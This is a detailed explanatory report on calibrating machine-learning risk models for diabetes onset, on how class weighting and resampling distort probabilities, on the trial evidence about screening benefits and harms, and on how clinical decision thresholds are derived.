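A calibration plot compares predicted with observed risk. The usual method is to sort people by predicted probability, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot the share of each group who developed the disease against the group's average prediction. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it mean the model overestimates risk.

Two numbers summarise the plot. To obtain the calibration intercept, a statistician keeps the model's log odds as they are and estimates the single constant that must be added to make the average risk right:

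log odds of disease = intercept + predicted log odds

The ideal calibration intercept is 0. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average, and an intercept of −0.69 means the predicted odds are about twice what they should be. Some studies instead estimate the intercept and slope together, and their intercepts can't be interpreted this simply.

The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too spread out:

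log odds of disease = constant + slope × predicted log odds

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low, as happens with overfitting. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and predictions of 4% are correct, a person given a prediction of 20% has a true risk of about 9%, and a person given 1% has a true risk of about 2%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together.

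Another common measure in machine-learning papers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and the score reflects ranking as well as calibration. At an incidence of 4%, giving everybody a probability of 4% scores 0.038. A model that scores much higher than this gives worse probabilities than ignoring the patients' records would.

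The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, usually across ten bands of equal width. For a rare disease, it can hide errors among the people a service would flag. In the invented population, about 91% of people have a predicted risk below 10%, so they fall into the first band and dominate the average. Those flagged at a 10% threshold have only about 9% of the weight. Seto and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own data.

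### What class weighting does to the probabilities

Developers often give each case more weight in the loss because a calibrated model for a rare disease flags almost nobody at the default cutoff of 50%. The usual weight is the ratio of non-cases to cases, which is 24 in the invented population. The XGBoost setting for this weight is `scale_pos_weight`.

The effect on the probabilities follows from the algorithm. Boosting keeps moving the score of a group until its residuals add up to zero. Take 100 similar people, 4 of whom will develop the disease, and let q be the probability the model gives them. Without weights, 4 × (1 − q) = 96 × q, so q is 4%. With each case weighted by 24, the balance becomes:

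24 × 4 × (1 − q) = 96 × q

Now q is 50%. In general, for a true risk p and a weight w:

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds. With w = 24, the model's output changes as follows.

| True risk | Probability shown |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 86% |

If a service applies a 10% threshold to these probabilities, it flags everyone whose true risk is above about 0.46%. In the invented population, that is about 90,000 of the 100,000 people, made up of almost all of the 4,000 future cases and nearly 86,000 false positives. The correctly calibrated model flagged 9,320 people. Both models have an AUC of 0.80, because multiplying everyone's odds by 24 doesn't change how they rank.

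A developer who knows the weight can reverse its effect by dividing the odds by 24, or can apply a threshold of 73% instead of the intended 10%. Treating the weighted output as a probability is dangerous. XGBoost's tuning advice, reproduced in Federated XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning*, allows balancing when only AUC matters, but not when the probability must be right.

The rule is approximate, because early stopping and shrinkage can keep the scores from reaching the balance point. It also assumes that groups contain both cases and non-cases. In Liu's experiments, class weights raised the ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058, far less than the rule would suggest, probably because the models fitted their training data very closely. The random forests, for example, grew each tree until every leaf held a single outcome, and weighting the cases in a leaf that contains only cases doesn't change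 its predicted probability.

### Resampling the training data

Resampling serves the same purpose by changing the data. Random undersampling discards non-cases, and random oversampling duplicates cases. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates new cases. It picks a real case, finds a similar one among its nearest neighbours, and places a new record at a random point between them. To balance the hypothetical population, undersampling would discard 92,000 of the 96,000 non-cases. This would multiply the odds by 24, as weighting does, but leave far less data to learn from.

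Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE. They estimated from a random sample of 300 applications that 37% resampled the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. A synthetic training record can then lie close to a real patient in the test set, so the test result may look better than it should.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real clinical data in *Tipping the Balance*. They used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, in which between 1.9% and 34.9% of records had the outcome. They trained several kinds of model on each dataset, first unaltered and then balanced 1:1 by each of the three methods, and left the test data unbalanced. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling (which could be chance) and −0.01 with SMOTE.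 Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

One of the ten datasets closely matches the invented population. It covers 45,431 American adults, 4.0% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, so the model is diagnostic, but the arithmetic is the same. The results for XGBoost were:

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
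| Random oversampling | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 | 0.87 |
| Random undersampling | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 | 0.82 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 | 0.82 |

Under the rule for the odds, the intercept after balancing should be about −ln(24) = −3.18, and the intercepts for random oversampling and undersampling were both close to this. Their Brier scores, for which higher is worse, were more than four times the score from giving everyone a probability of 4%. The models in the first three rows did not differ in AUC.

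Undersampling clearly improved the AUC in only one dataset, which contained 3.7 million glucose readings from intensive care. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Probabilities can also be poor when the data are left unchanged. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes had an intercept of −3.30 on the original data.

In earlier simulations, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues also found that all three methods made logistic regression strongly overestimate risk (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, 2022).

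Liu found that undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) much more than SMOTE or random oversampling did. Averaged over five datasets, two types of tree model and ten repetitions, the ECE was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. The worst result came from a dataset with 70 non-cases for every case and only 34 cases, where undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395.

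Liu attributes this extreme result mainly to the training set of only about 50 records, because a control model trained on equally few records had almost the same error. But the control sample was also balanced 1:1, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the small sample from the effect of the changed ratio. The ratio alone could account for most of the error, because it would raise the average predicted risk from 1.4% to around 50%.

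### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies each person's log loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves, so training concentrates on people who are hard to classify. For a person who develops the disease, the loss is −(1 − q)^γ × ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of disease. A larger γ concentrates training more on hard-to-classify people, and γ = 0 gives ordinary log loss.

When γ is above 0, the prediction that minimises the loss differs from the true risk. At γ = 1, a true risk of 4% produces a prediction of about 14.5%. *Estimating Calibrated Risks Using Focal Loss and Gradient-Boosted Trees* used this loss to predict cancer in the first year after a lung transplant. The tenth of patients at lowest risk received an average prediction of 7.6%, but 0.2% of them developed cancer. In the highest tenth, the average prediction was 18.5%, and 5.2% developed cancer.

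If γ is known, an exact formula converts a focal-loss model's output back to a probability. This correction lowered the two average predictions to 0.35% and 4.4% without changing the AUC. The benefit of using focal loss is doubtful. It raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.755 for one-year cancer risk, but made little difference over longer periods. For diabetes status in 229,474 survey responses, the corrected model and ordinary XGBoost had the same Brier score.

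### Recalibrating a finished model

Recalibration adds a final step that maps each predicted probability to a better calibrated one, without changing the trees. Developers estimate this mapping using data from people outside the training set, among whom the disease occurs at its natural frequency.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's log odds as the only input:

new log odds = A × old log odds + B

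B moves all the predictions up or down, and A spreads them out or draws them together. For a model trained with cases weighted by 24 that is otherwise well calibrated, the fit would give A = 1 and B = −3.18. A moderate amount of data is enough to estimate two numbers, but for a rare disease the precision depends on the number of cases. If only B needs estimating, 100 cases are enough to estimate the average odds to within about 20% either way, however many non-cases there are.

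Isotonic regression assumes only that the calibrated probability never falls as the predicted risk rises. Suppose four groups of equal size, in increasing order of predicted risk, have observed rates of 3%, 6%, 5% and 9%. The method merges the middle two and gives both 5.5%. It can correct irregular errors that Platt scaling cannot, but it needs more data because each step depends only on the outcomes of the people within it. In the lung transplant study, which had few cases, isotonic regression gave worse Brier scores than Platt scaling. The two methods did about equally well on the much larger diabetes survey.

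Neither method makes the model better at distinguishing future cases from non-cases. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and Platt scaling with a positive A does not change that order. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two people, but it gives some of them the same probability, and these ties can change the AUC slightly.

The studies seem to disagree about how much damage recalibration can repair. In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025, both lower than the ECE of the models trained without resampling. Average AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848 with Platt scaling, and the procedure required reserving 30% of the training data for recalibration. Liu also recommends recalibration after undersampling, but tested it only on SMOTE models.

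In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios, with 2,000 datasets in each, and trained 30 combinations of algorithm and balancing method on every dataset. In a scenario with 2% events and about 1,800 training records, XGBoost had a calibration slope of 0.84 without balancing and between 0.20 and 0.52 with it. Even after recalibration, the balanced models were rarely better calibrated than the unbalanced ones.

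The two studies meant different things by recalibration. Carriero and colleagues estimated only the intercept, which amounts to Platt scaling with A fixed at 1. That corrects the average risk but leaves a slope of 0.20 unchanged. Full Platt scaling would also have corrected the slope, at least in the data used to fit it. No recalibration could have restored the ranking, which worsened in the same scenario, where the AUC of XGBoost fell from 0.82 to 0.76 after random oversampling.

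Predicted probabilities can sometimes be corrected using the class ratio alone, without new data. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* derives a correction for random undersampling and oversampling from the change in the ratio. Liu tried a similar formula on models trained with SMOTE, and the ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096, compared with 0.026 after isotonic regression. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the cases look like as well as how many there are, but the formula may also have overcorrected because these models fit their training data closely.

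Recalibration carries over any errors in the outcome data used to fit it, such as missing diagnosis codes, and the corrected probabilities can become wrong again when the model is used in a new population.

### Boosting and logistic regression for diabetes onset

Logistic regression also minimises log loss, but it gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. Boosted trees can fit curved relationships and interactions between inputs, which helps only if there is enough data to estimate them.

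Seto and colleagues made the most direct comparison for diabetes onset, using health check-ups of 277,651 people in Osaka. Of these people, 15,900 (5.7%) developed diabetes within three years. The team gave both models the same 16 inputs, including HbA1c, and tested them by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the people and testing on the remaining fifth until each fifth had been tested once.

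| | Boosting (LightGBM) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |
| Log loss | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| AUC | 0.844 | 0.826 |

Boosting was better on all three measures, but logistic regression was also off by less than half a percentage point on average. It mainly erred by somewhat underestimating risk for people whose risk it put between 20% and 50%, which would matter to a service with a threshold in that range.

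Boosting's advantage in calibration depended on the amount of data. When the team trained both models on smaller random samples, calibration was similar up to about 4,500 people, and boosting was better from about 10,000. With 1,000 people, calibration varied more from sample to sample for the boosted models than for the regressions, so any one boosted model was more likely to be badly calibrated.

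The regression had only 17 parameters and no nonlinear terms or interactions, which statisticians often add when they have this much data, so the study probably overstates what boosting contributes. It also included only people who returned for a later check-up, about half of those who had a first one, and tested the models within the same population. There is little other evidence. Seto and colleagues found that only one of nine earlier studies comparing machine learning with logistic regression for diabetes mentioned calibration.

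## What true and false positives lead to for patients and health systems

In the invented population, even a well-calibrated model with a 10% threshold flags 7,680 people who will not develop the disease within five years. What they lose depends on whether the flag leads to a blood test, a lifestyle programme or long-term medication. The 1,640 true positives benefit only if the action that follows prevents the disease, delays it or makes it milder.

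### A confirmatory blood test

One flag can lead to several appointments. Park, Simmons and colleagues (2008), in *Screening for type 2 diabetes is feasible, acceptable, but associated with increased…*, used a risk score to find people in two English general practices who were likely to have undiagnosed diabetes, and invited a random sample of 116 for testing. Of the 95 who came, 43 had a raised first result and needed a second visit for a fasting test. Thirty-seven returned, and 13 of them needed a two-hour glucose tolerance test at the same visit. In total, 132 visits led to six diagnoses of diabetes. A modern pathway should take fewer visits because an HbA1c test needs no fasting.

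Six weeks after their last contact with the programme, the invited people had an average score of 37.6 on an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, compared with 34.1 for similar people who were not invited. The six people with a new diagnosis averaged 46.7. Without them, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. However, they can account for only about one point of the 3.5-point gap, so testing may have worried some of the others too.

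A larger study, *Psychological impact of screening for type 2 diabetes* (Eborall, Griffin and colleagues, 2007), followed 7,380 high-risk adults. It found no significant difference in anxiety, depression or worry between those invited for screening and controls, just after the first test or at two later points up to 15 months. People whose first test was positive were slightly more worried than those whose test was negative. This is better evidence that screening causes no lasting distress, although the questionnaires could have missed a brief rise at six weeks. Both studies concerned tests for existing diabetes, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react to a five-year forecast.

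A blood test can bring forward the diagnosis of someone who already has diabetes and qualify others for a prevention programme, but it doesn't prevent the disease by itself. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay…* estimates how much earlier screening could diagnose diabetes, using blood tests taken at UK Biobank enrolment. According to the study, neither participants nor their doctors received the results. The 1,703 participants with undiagnosed diabetes waited a median of 2.2 years for a diagnosis, according to Diabetes on the Net. Their median HbA1c rose from 51.3 mmol/mol at enrolment to 58.2 at diagnosis.

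Whether those two years affect survival is less clear. *Screening for type 2 diabetes and population mortality over 10 years (ADDITION-Cambridge)* (Simmons, Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues, 2012) provides the main randomised evidence. The trial assigned 28 general practices to screening and five to no screening, and followed 20,184 people aged 40 to 69 whose risk scores put them at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. In the screening practices, 11,737 people attended screening and 466 were diagnosed with diabetes. After a median of 9.6 years, the death rate was 6% higher in the screening practices, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% lower to 25% higher.

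The trial makes a large benefit across the whole high-risk group unlikely, but a benefit to the 466 could have gone unnoticed because they made up only 3% of the high-risk people in the screening practices. If they would otherwise have died at twice the average rate and early diagnosis halved their death rate, screening would have prevented about 45 of roughly 1,500 deaths, a 3% reduction that a trial of this size could not detect.

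Follow-up may also have been too short. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises on screening, cites a British trial in people with newly diagnosed diabetes in which intensive glucose control reduced deaths over 20 years but not over shorter periods. Comparisons of people diagnosed earlier and later have had mixed results. *Screening for type 2 diabetes* describes a Danish programme in which diagnosis 2.2 years earlier was associated with lower mortality, and an English cohort in which diagnosis 3.3 years earlier made no difference to health outcomes.

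### A lifestyle programme

The case for acting before diabetes begins is stronger. Three trials followed people with raised blood sugar for decades or close to it. The US Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP) compared an intensive lifestyle programme, the drug metformin and a placebo. *The cost-effectiveness of diabetes prevention* describes the lifestyle programme as 16 one-to-one lessons in the first 24 weeks, followed by usually monthly sessions. Knowler, Doherty and colleagues (2025) report the 21-year results in *Long-term effects and effect heterogeneity of lifestyle and metformin interventions*. *Vascular memory* summarises the Finnish trial, and *The Evolution of Diabetes Treatment Through the Ages* summarises the Chinese trial, known as Da Qing.

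| Trial | People | Early result | Long-term result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP, United States | 3,234 | Over 3 years, 58% fewer new cases with lifestyle change and 31% fewer with metformin | Over 21 years, rate of new diabetes 24% lower with lifestyle change and 17% lower with metformin |
| Finnish Diabetes Prevention Study | 522 | After 4 years, 11% had diabetes, against 23% of controls | No reduction in cardiovascular disease or deaths in 10 years |
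| Da Qing, China | 577 | After 6 years, 41% to 46% had diabetes, against 68% of controls | After 30 years, onset delayed by a median of 4 years and life expectancy up by 1.4 years |

In the DPP, the lifestyle programme added 3.5 years to the median time without diabetes. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* reports that after 15 years, 55% of the lifestyle group had developed diabetes, compared with 62% of the placebo group. For many true positives, the benefit is therefore a later diagnosis. The 15-year comparison somewhat understates the programme's effect because the investigators offered every group a lifestyle course after the main trial ended.

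Ordinary programmes achieve less than the US Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP) did. Reviewers for the US Preventive Services Task Force pooled 23 trials with 12,915 participants and found that lifestyle programmes reduced progression to diabetes by 22%. The DPP asked participants to lose 7% of their body weight, about 6.6 kg for the average person in the trial. In England's national programme, people lost an average of 2.3 kg, according to *Referral to the NHS Diabetes Prevention Programme and conversion from nondiabetic hyperglycaemia to type 2 diabetes mellitus*.

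If all 9,320 people flagged at the 10% threshold joined a programme that reduced onset by 22%, about 360 of the 1,640 who would otherwise develop diabetes within the five years would avoid or postpone it. The other 1,280 would develop it despite attending. That is one fewer case for every 26 people enrolled. This figure is optimistic because some people would decline to join, and because the trials tested people with raised blood sugar, which many of those flagged by a model may not have.

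It is also uncertain how much delaying a diabetes diagnosis through treatment reduces heart attacks or deaths. The USPSTF found 38 trials of treatment for prediabetes that reported health outcomes, and overall they showed no significant difference in deaths or cardiovascular events. The exception is the Da Qing trial, in which 46% of the lifestyle groups had died after 30 years, compared with 56% of controls. However, the groups differed at the start in ways that probably favoured the lifestyle groups.

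Someone wrongly flagged as high risk and sent to a lifestyle programme mainly loses time. England's programme offers at least 13 sessions over at least nine months, according to *Brief lifestyle interventions for prediabetes in primary care*. Physical harm is small. In the DPP, the lifestyle group reported 24.1 musculoskeletal problems per 100 person-years, compared with 21.1 in the control group. Participants in the pooled trials lost 1.2 kg more than controls and lowered their systolic blood pressure by 1.7 mmHg more, and people who would never have developed diabetes can share these benefits.

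### Long-term medication

With a drug, the balance of benefit and harm depends much more on whether the flag was right. *External validation and application of a machine learning–based model for diabetes progression* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a gradient-boosted onset-prediction model to 3,081 participants in the Diabetes Prevention Program. It classed 1,097 as high risk and 1,984 as lower risk, and calculated how many people had to be treated for three years to prevent one case of diabetes.

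| Predicted risk | Lifestyle programme | Metformin |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 6 |
| Lower | 16 | 67 |

Preventing one case therefore took about 18 person-years of metformin in the high-risk group and about 200 in the lower-risk group. The lower-risk figure may be too favourable, since metformin had no statistically significant effect in that group. *The Effectiveness of Metformin in Diabetes Prevention* summarises an earlier reanalysis that found almost all of the drug's benefit in the quarter of participants at highest risk and none in the lowest quarter. Both analyses used the same trial, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate trials would be. Wang and colleagues call their finding exploratory because nobody had planned the comparison when the trial began.

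Metformin can cause side effects whether or not someone was going to develop diabetes. Three trials in the USPSTF's review found more stomach and bowel problems with metformin than without it. Lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is rare and occurs mainly in people whose kidneys work poorly. A false positive who takes metformin still gets some weight loss, about 2 kg more than with placebo in the DPP. Metformin is also a standard treatment for diabetes, so a true positive who takes it to delay diagnosis is partly starting the same drug sooner.

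People at high risk of diabetes differ in which treatment lowers their risk most. *Development and Validation of a Diabetes Risk Prediction Model With Individualized Preventive Intervention Effects* (2025) estimated each Diabetes Prevention Program participant's three-year risk on the lifestyle programme, metformin and placebo. For 86% of participants, the lifestyle programme gave the lowest estimated risk, averaging 10%, compared with 17% on metformin and 22% on placebo. For the rest, metformin gave the lowest, averaging 15%, compared with 20% on the lifestyle programme and 27% on placebo. An ordinary onset-prediction model gives each person only one probability, so it cannot distinguish these two groups.

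### Labels and overdiagnosis

Some people flagged by a model are diagnosed with prediabetes after a follow-up blood test. In the United States, 34.5% of adults meet the criteria. Wang and colleagues note that each year about as many people with prediabetes return to normal blood sugar as progress to diabetes. The diagnosis also depends on the country. *Optimizing strategies to identify high risk of developing type 2 diabetes* gives the lower limit for HbA1c as 5.7% in American guidance and 6.0% in English guidance, so a person at 5.8% would meet the American criterion but not the English one.

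A true positive can still be an overdiagnosis, which is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Someone flagged at 74 who develops mild diabetes at 78 and dies of something else at 85 counts as a correct prediction, though the diagnosis may have brought only check-ups and tablets. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *UK NSC Type 2 Diabetes Consultation* (2026) raises this concern about people with mild or slowly rising blood sugar. It lists unnecessary labelling, anxiety and drug treatment without clear benefit as possible results, but gives no estimate of how many people are affected.

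Some false positives are people who develop the disease later than predicted. In the long follow-up of the Diabetes Prevention Program, 56% of the people whom Wang and colleagues had placed in the lower-risk group developed diabetes, compared with 81% of the high-risk group.

By definition, the abnormality in chronic kidney disease must last more than three months. Garimella (2026), in *Nearly 9 in 10 US Adults With CKD Don't Know They Have It*, argues that repeating an abnormal test guards against overdiagnosis. Repeating the test rules out temporary abnormalities, but it cannot show whether a stable, slightly low result in an older person will ever lead to kidney failure. Because of the repeat, a patient wrongly flagged by a kidney model may need two rounds of blood and urine tests.

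Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, argues for finding chronic kidney disease earlier. Nearly nine in ten American adults with the disease don't know they have it, and several newer drugs have slowed its progression in large trials, even in early stages. Those trials show that treatment works in people already identified, but a screening programme also needs doctors to act on the flag. In a 2026 trial in 65 Stockholm health centres, electronic alerts about missing kidney tests did not improve screening or later care (Créon, 2026, *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening*).

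### Missed cases and false reassurance

At the 10% threshold, the model misses 2,360 future cases. These people are worse off than they would be without the model only if a low score replaces a test they would otherwise have had. In the earlier example, doctors test 20,000 of the 100,000 people on their own judgement and reach 2,000 of the future cases. If the service instead tests only the 9,320 people whom the model flags, it reaches 1,640. This cuts testing by more than half, but at least 360 people who will develop the disease lose a test. No one loses a test if doctors go on testing the patients they are worried about and use the model only to add names.

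Low scores might also do harm by making people careless about their health. Paddison, Eborall and colleagues (2009), in *Are people with negative diabetes screening tests falsely reassured?*, looked for this effect in 5,334 adults from the ADDITION-Cambridge practices. People who tested negative did not differ from unscreened controls in how they rated their own risk or health, or in whether they intended to change their behaviour, at any point up to 15 months. Just after the first test they rated their risk relative to other people slightly lower, but this difference had disappeared by three to six months.

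The finding is reassuring about negative blood tests, but it does not cover low model scores, because all the participants were in the top quarter for risk. The researchers also measured what patients believed, whereas a low score could do more harm by leading a doctor to decide against a test. A review in the BMJ, reported by the doctors' magazine Pulse, warned that inaccurate screening would falsely reassure some people and leave them without a prevention programme. They would miss the programme even if they did not feel reassured.

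### How many false positives are acceptable

Screening bodies have drawn different conclusions about diabetes screening from much the same trials. The USPSTF recommended in 2021 that doctors test adults aged 35 to 70 who have overweight or obesity, and refer those with prediabetes to a preventive programme. It judged the net benefit moderate, and suggested that testing every three years may be reasonable for people with normal results. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend population screening. Its latest review, in March 2026, found no evidence that screening is more beneficial than not screening, according to its *Diabetes* page.

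The disagreement is largely over what counts as a benefit. The American panel gave weight to trials in which treating prediabetes delayed diabetes. The British committee asked for randomised evidence that population screening itself helps. It found two trials, and neither showed fewer deaths. The countries differ less in practice, because England already tests many high-risk adults through its NHS Health Check.

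The UK NSC's *Population screening for type 2 diabetes in adults* includes an objection from the charity Diabetes UK, which argues that treatment has improved a lot since the trials. The charity cites an estimate that new guidance on diabetes drugs could prevent around 17,000 deaths in three years. That estimate is for better treatment of people with diabetes, so it doesn't show how many deaths screening would prevent. The charity also acknowledges that it has no new randomised evidence. Still, if treatment has improved as much as it believes, an earlier diagnosis is worth more now than when ADDITION-Cambridge began in 2001.

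In 2012, the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for kidney disease. It published a plan for a new review in 2023 but had issued no draft recommendation by late September 2026. That month, the government appointed eight new members to the task force (Gleeson, 2026, *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*).

There is a good argument for tolerating many false positives when the follow-up is cheap and safe. Lowering the threshold to 4% wrongly flags about 15 more people for each extra case found. If each of them only gives one blood sample and hears that the result is normal, many patients and doctors would accept that for a chance to delay diabetes. The evidence on anxiety and false reassurance mostly supports this view, and a wrongly flagged person who then loses weight may even benefit.

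Park and colleagues counter that a very small harm to most people can outweigh a large benefit to a few. The first action may also lead to more expensive ones. In the English pathway, someone whose HbA1c stays just below the diabetes range could be referred to an intensive programme and have ten further tests in ten years without ever developing diabetes.

### The load on clinics

A test that is a small burden for each patient can still overwhelm a clinic when many patients need it. The next table shows how much work there would be if everyone flagged in the invented population received the same intervention. The figures are based on ten minutes per blood test, groups of 15 people that meet for 16 hours in total, and five years of drug treatment.

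| | 10% threshold | 4% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 9,320 | 29,760 |
| False positives among them | 7,680 | 26,880 |
| Staff hours for one blood test each | 1,550 | 4,960 |
| Lifestyle groups needed | 620 | 1,980 |
| Staff hours to run the groups | 9,900 | 31,700 |
| Person-years of medication | 46,600 | 148,800 |
| Cases delayed or avoided if the lifestyle programme cuts onset by 22% | 360 | 630 |

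At the lower threshold, the lifestyle programme would enrol 20,440 more people and delay about 270 more cases, or 75 more people enrolled for each extra case delayed. A blood test before enrolment would reduce the number of groups, but staff would still be needed to do the tests.

When capacity is fixed, each extra appointment takes the place of another. Suppose the practices serving these 100,000 adults can carry out 20,000 blood tests a year and already use them all. If none of the flagged people would have had a test anyway, testing everyone flagged at the 10% threshold would displace 9,320 other patients, nearly half of those tested each year. At 4%, the flagged people alone would need 9,760 more tests than the practices can carry out in a year. The harm depends on who has to wait. Postponing a routine repeat test may do no harm, but postponing a test for someone with symptoms could delay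 treatment for a disease they already have. The model's two-by-two table does not include these displaced patients, because it covers only the people the model scored and one disease.

Finding people at risk also helps little if there is nothing to offer them. The *Banting memorial lecture 2025* reports that the NHS Health Check was identifying large numbers of people with prediabetes in England when there were very few services to help them reduce their risk.

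Repeated screening adds to the false positives. Suppose the service scores everyone once a year for five years at the 10% threshold, and the 96,000 people who stay well remain so until five years after the last round. The first round flags 7,680 of them. Later rounds would flag the same people again if their scores never changed, but if the rounds were independent, they would flag 34% of the 96,000 (1 − 0.92⁵), or about 32,700 people, at least once.

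Real scores fall between these extremes, because age, weight and family history change slowly while laboratory results fluctuate. If each later round flagged 2% of the people not flagged before, the total would reach about 14,500, nearly twice the first-round number. A validation study that scores each person once would report a specificity of 92%, although 15% of the people who stay well would receive at least one false warning in five years.

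## How the decision threshold is set

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many unnecessary blood tests, courses or prescriptions are acceptable for each future case found. Developers can use decision theory to calculate the threshold directly from that number. Many use a statistical rule or the clinic's capacity instead, but the resulting threshold still implies such a number, sometimes one that few doctors would accept.

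### Deriving the threshold from harm and benefit

Let B be the benefit of acting on someone who would otherwise develop the disease, and H the harm of acting on someone who would have stayed well, both in the same units. For a person with probability p of developing the disease, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

This rearranges to:

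p > H / (H + B)

The decision threshold is 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is that of flagging someone who would develop the disease and the harm is that of flagging someone who would not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%.

American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A risk tool that leads to a blood test, as in England's diabetes pathway, operates at the lower threshold.

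Liu, Wei and Lehmann explain in *Applicability Area* that B and H are both differences between acting and not acting. B is therefore small when treatment works poorly, even if the disease is serious. Suppose that avoiding a case of diabetes is worth 50 times the burden of attending a lifestyle programme (an invented figure). If the programme prevents 22% of cases, as in the pooled trials, someone who would otherwise develop diabetes gains 0.22 × 50 = 11 on average, minus the burden of 1, so B is 10. H is the burden alone, 1, so the threshold is 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%. If the programme prevented 58% of cases, as the US Diabetes Prevention Program did over three years, B would be 28 and the threshold about 3%.

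A threshold of 10% means accepting nine false positives for each true positive among people whose risk is exactly 10%. Most people above the threshold have a higher risk, so the ratio among everyone flagged is lower, at 4.7 to 1 in the invented population. A committee that confused the two ratios and aimed for 9 to 1 among everyone flagged would set the threshold at about 4%, and the people just above it would include 24 false positives for each true positive.

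The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. If a model is miscalibrated, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) place the cutoff at the score where the observed risk reaches the intended threshold (*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*). For the class-weighted model described earlier, an intended threshold of 10% corresponds to a score of 73%.

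### What the common statistical rules imply

The next table applies several common rules to the invented population. The last column gives the number of false positives per true positive among people exactly at the threshold, which is also the ratio of B to H that the rule implies.

| Rule | Threshold | People flagged | True positives | False positives | Implied ratio of B to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
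| Software default | 50% | about 125 | about 75 | about 50 | 1 |
| Highest-risk 5% | 14% | 5,000 | 1,150 | 3,850 | 6 |
| Maximum F1 | 13% | 5,960 | 1,280 | 4,680 | 7 |
| Benefit nine times harm | 10% | 9,320 | 1,640 | 7,680 | 9 |
| Maximum Youden index | 4% | 29,760 | 2,880 | 26,880 | 24 |
| 90% sensitivity | 1.8% | 55,100 | 3,600 | 51,500 | 54 |

The default threshold of 50% is right only if a false positive does as much harm as a true positive does good. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that choosing the threshold that misclassifies the fewest people makes the same assumption. They compared this rule with a threshold based on consequences, using ADNEX, a diagnostic model for ovarian tumours. They estimated that death or severe illness would follow 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers and 5% of unnecessary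 operations. The benefit of detecting a cancer (B) is then 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of an unnecessary operation (H) is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or 6%. The model missed 2% of cancers at that threshold and 12% at 31%, the threshold that misclassified the fewest women.

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Youden wrote that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that this is true only when half the population has the disease. For a calibrated model, maximising the index sets the threshold at the prevalence, or at the incidence if the model predicts onset. This gives finding a case 24 times the weight of avoiding a false positive in the invented population, 99 times at an incidence of 1%, and about three times among people with prediabetes, 23% of whom progress in five years.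 The weight changes even though a false positive leads to the same blood test in each group. Smits doubts that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

Smits still sees a use for the index in screening for rare diseases, where it favours sensitivity. That is reasonable if a positive result only leads to a doctor's visit, but it would be much harder to defend if everyone above the 4% threshold received a drug.

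F1 combines PPV and sensitivity into one score and leaves out true negatives:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that the best threshold for a calibrated model is half the highest F1 it can reach. The maximum in the invented population is about 0.26, so the threshold is 13%. For the same patients and follow-up, a model with an AUC of 0.90 would have a higher maximum F1 and a threshold of about 22%. A useless model that gave everyone a probability of 4% would maximise F1 by flagging all 100,000 people.

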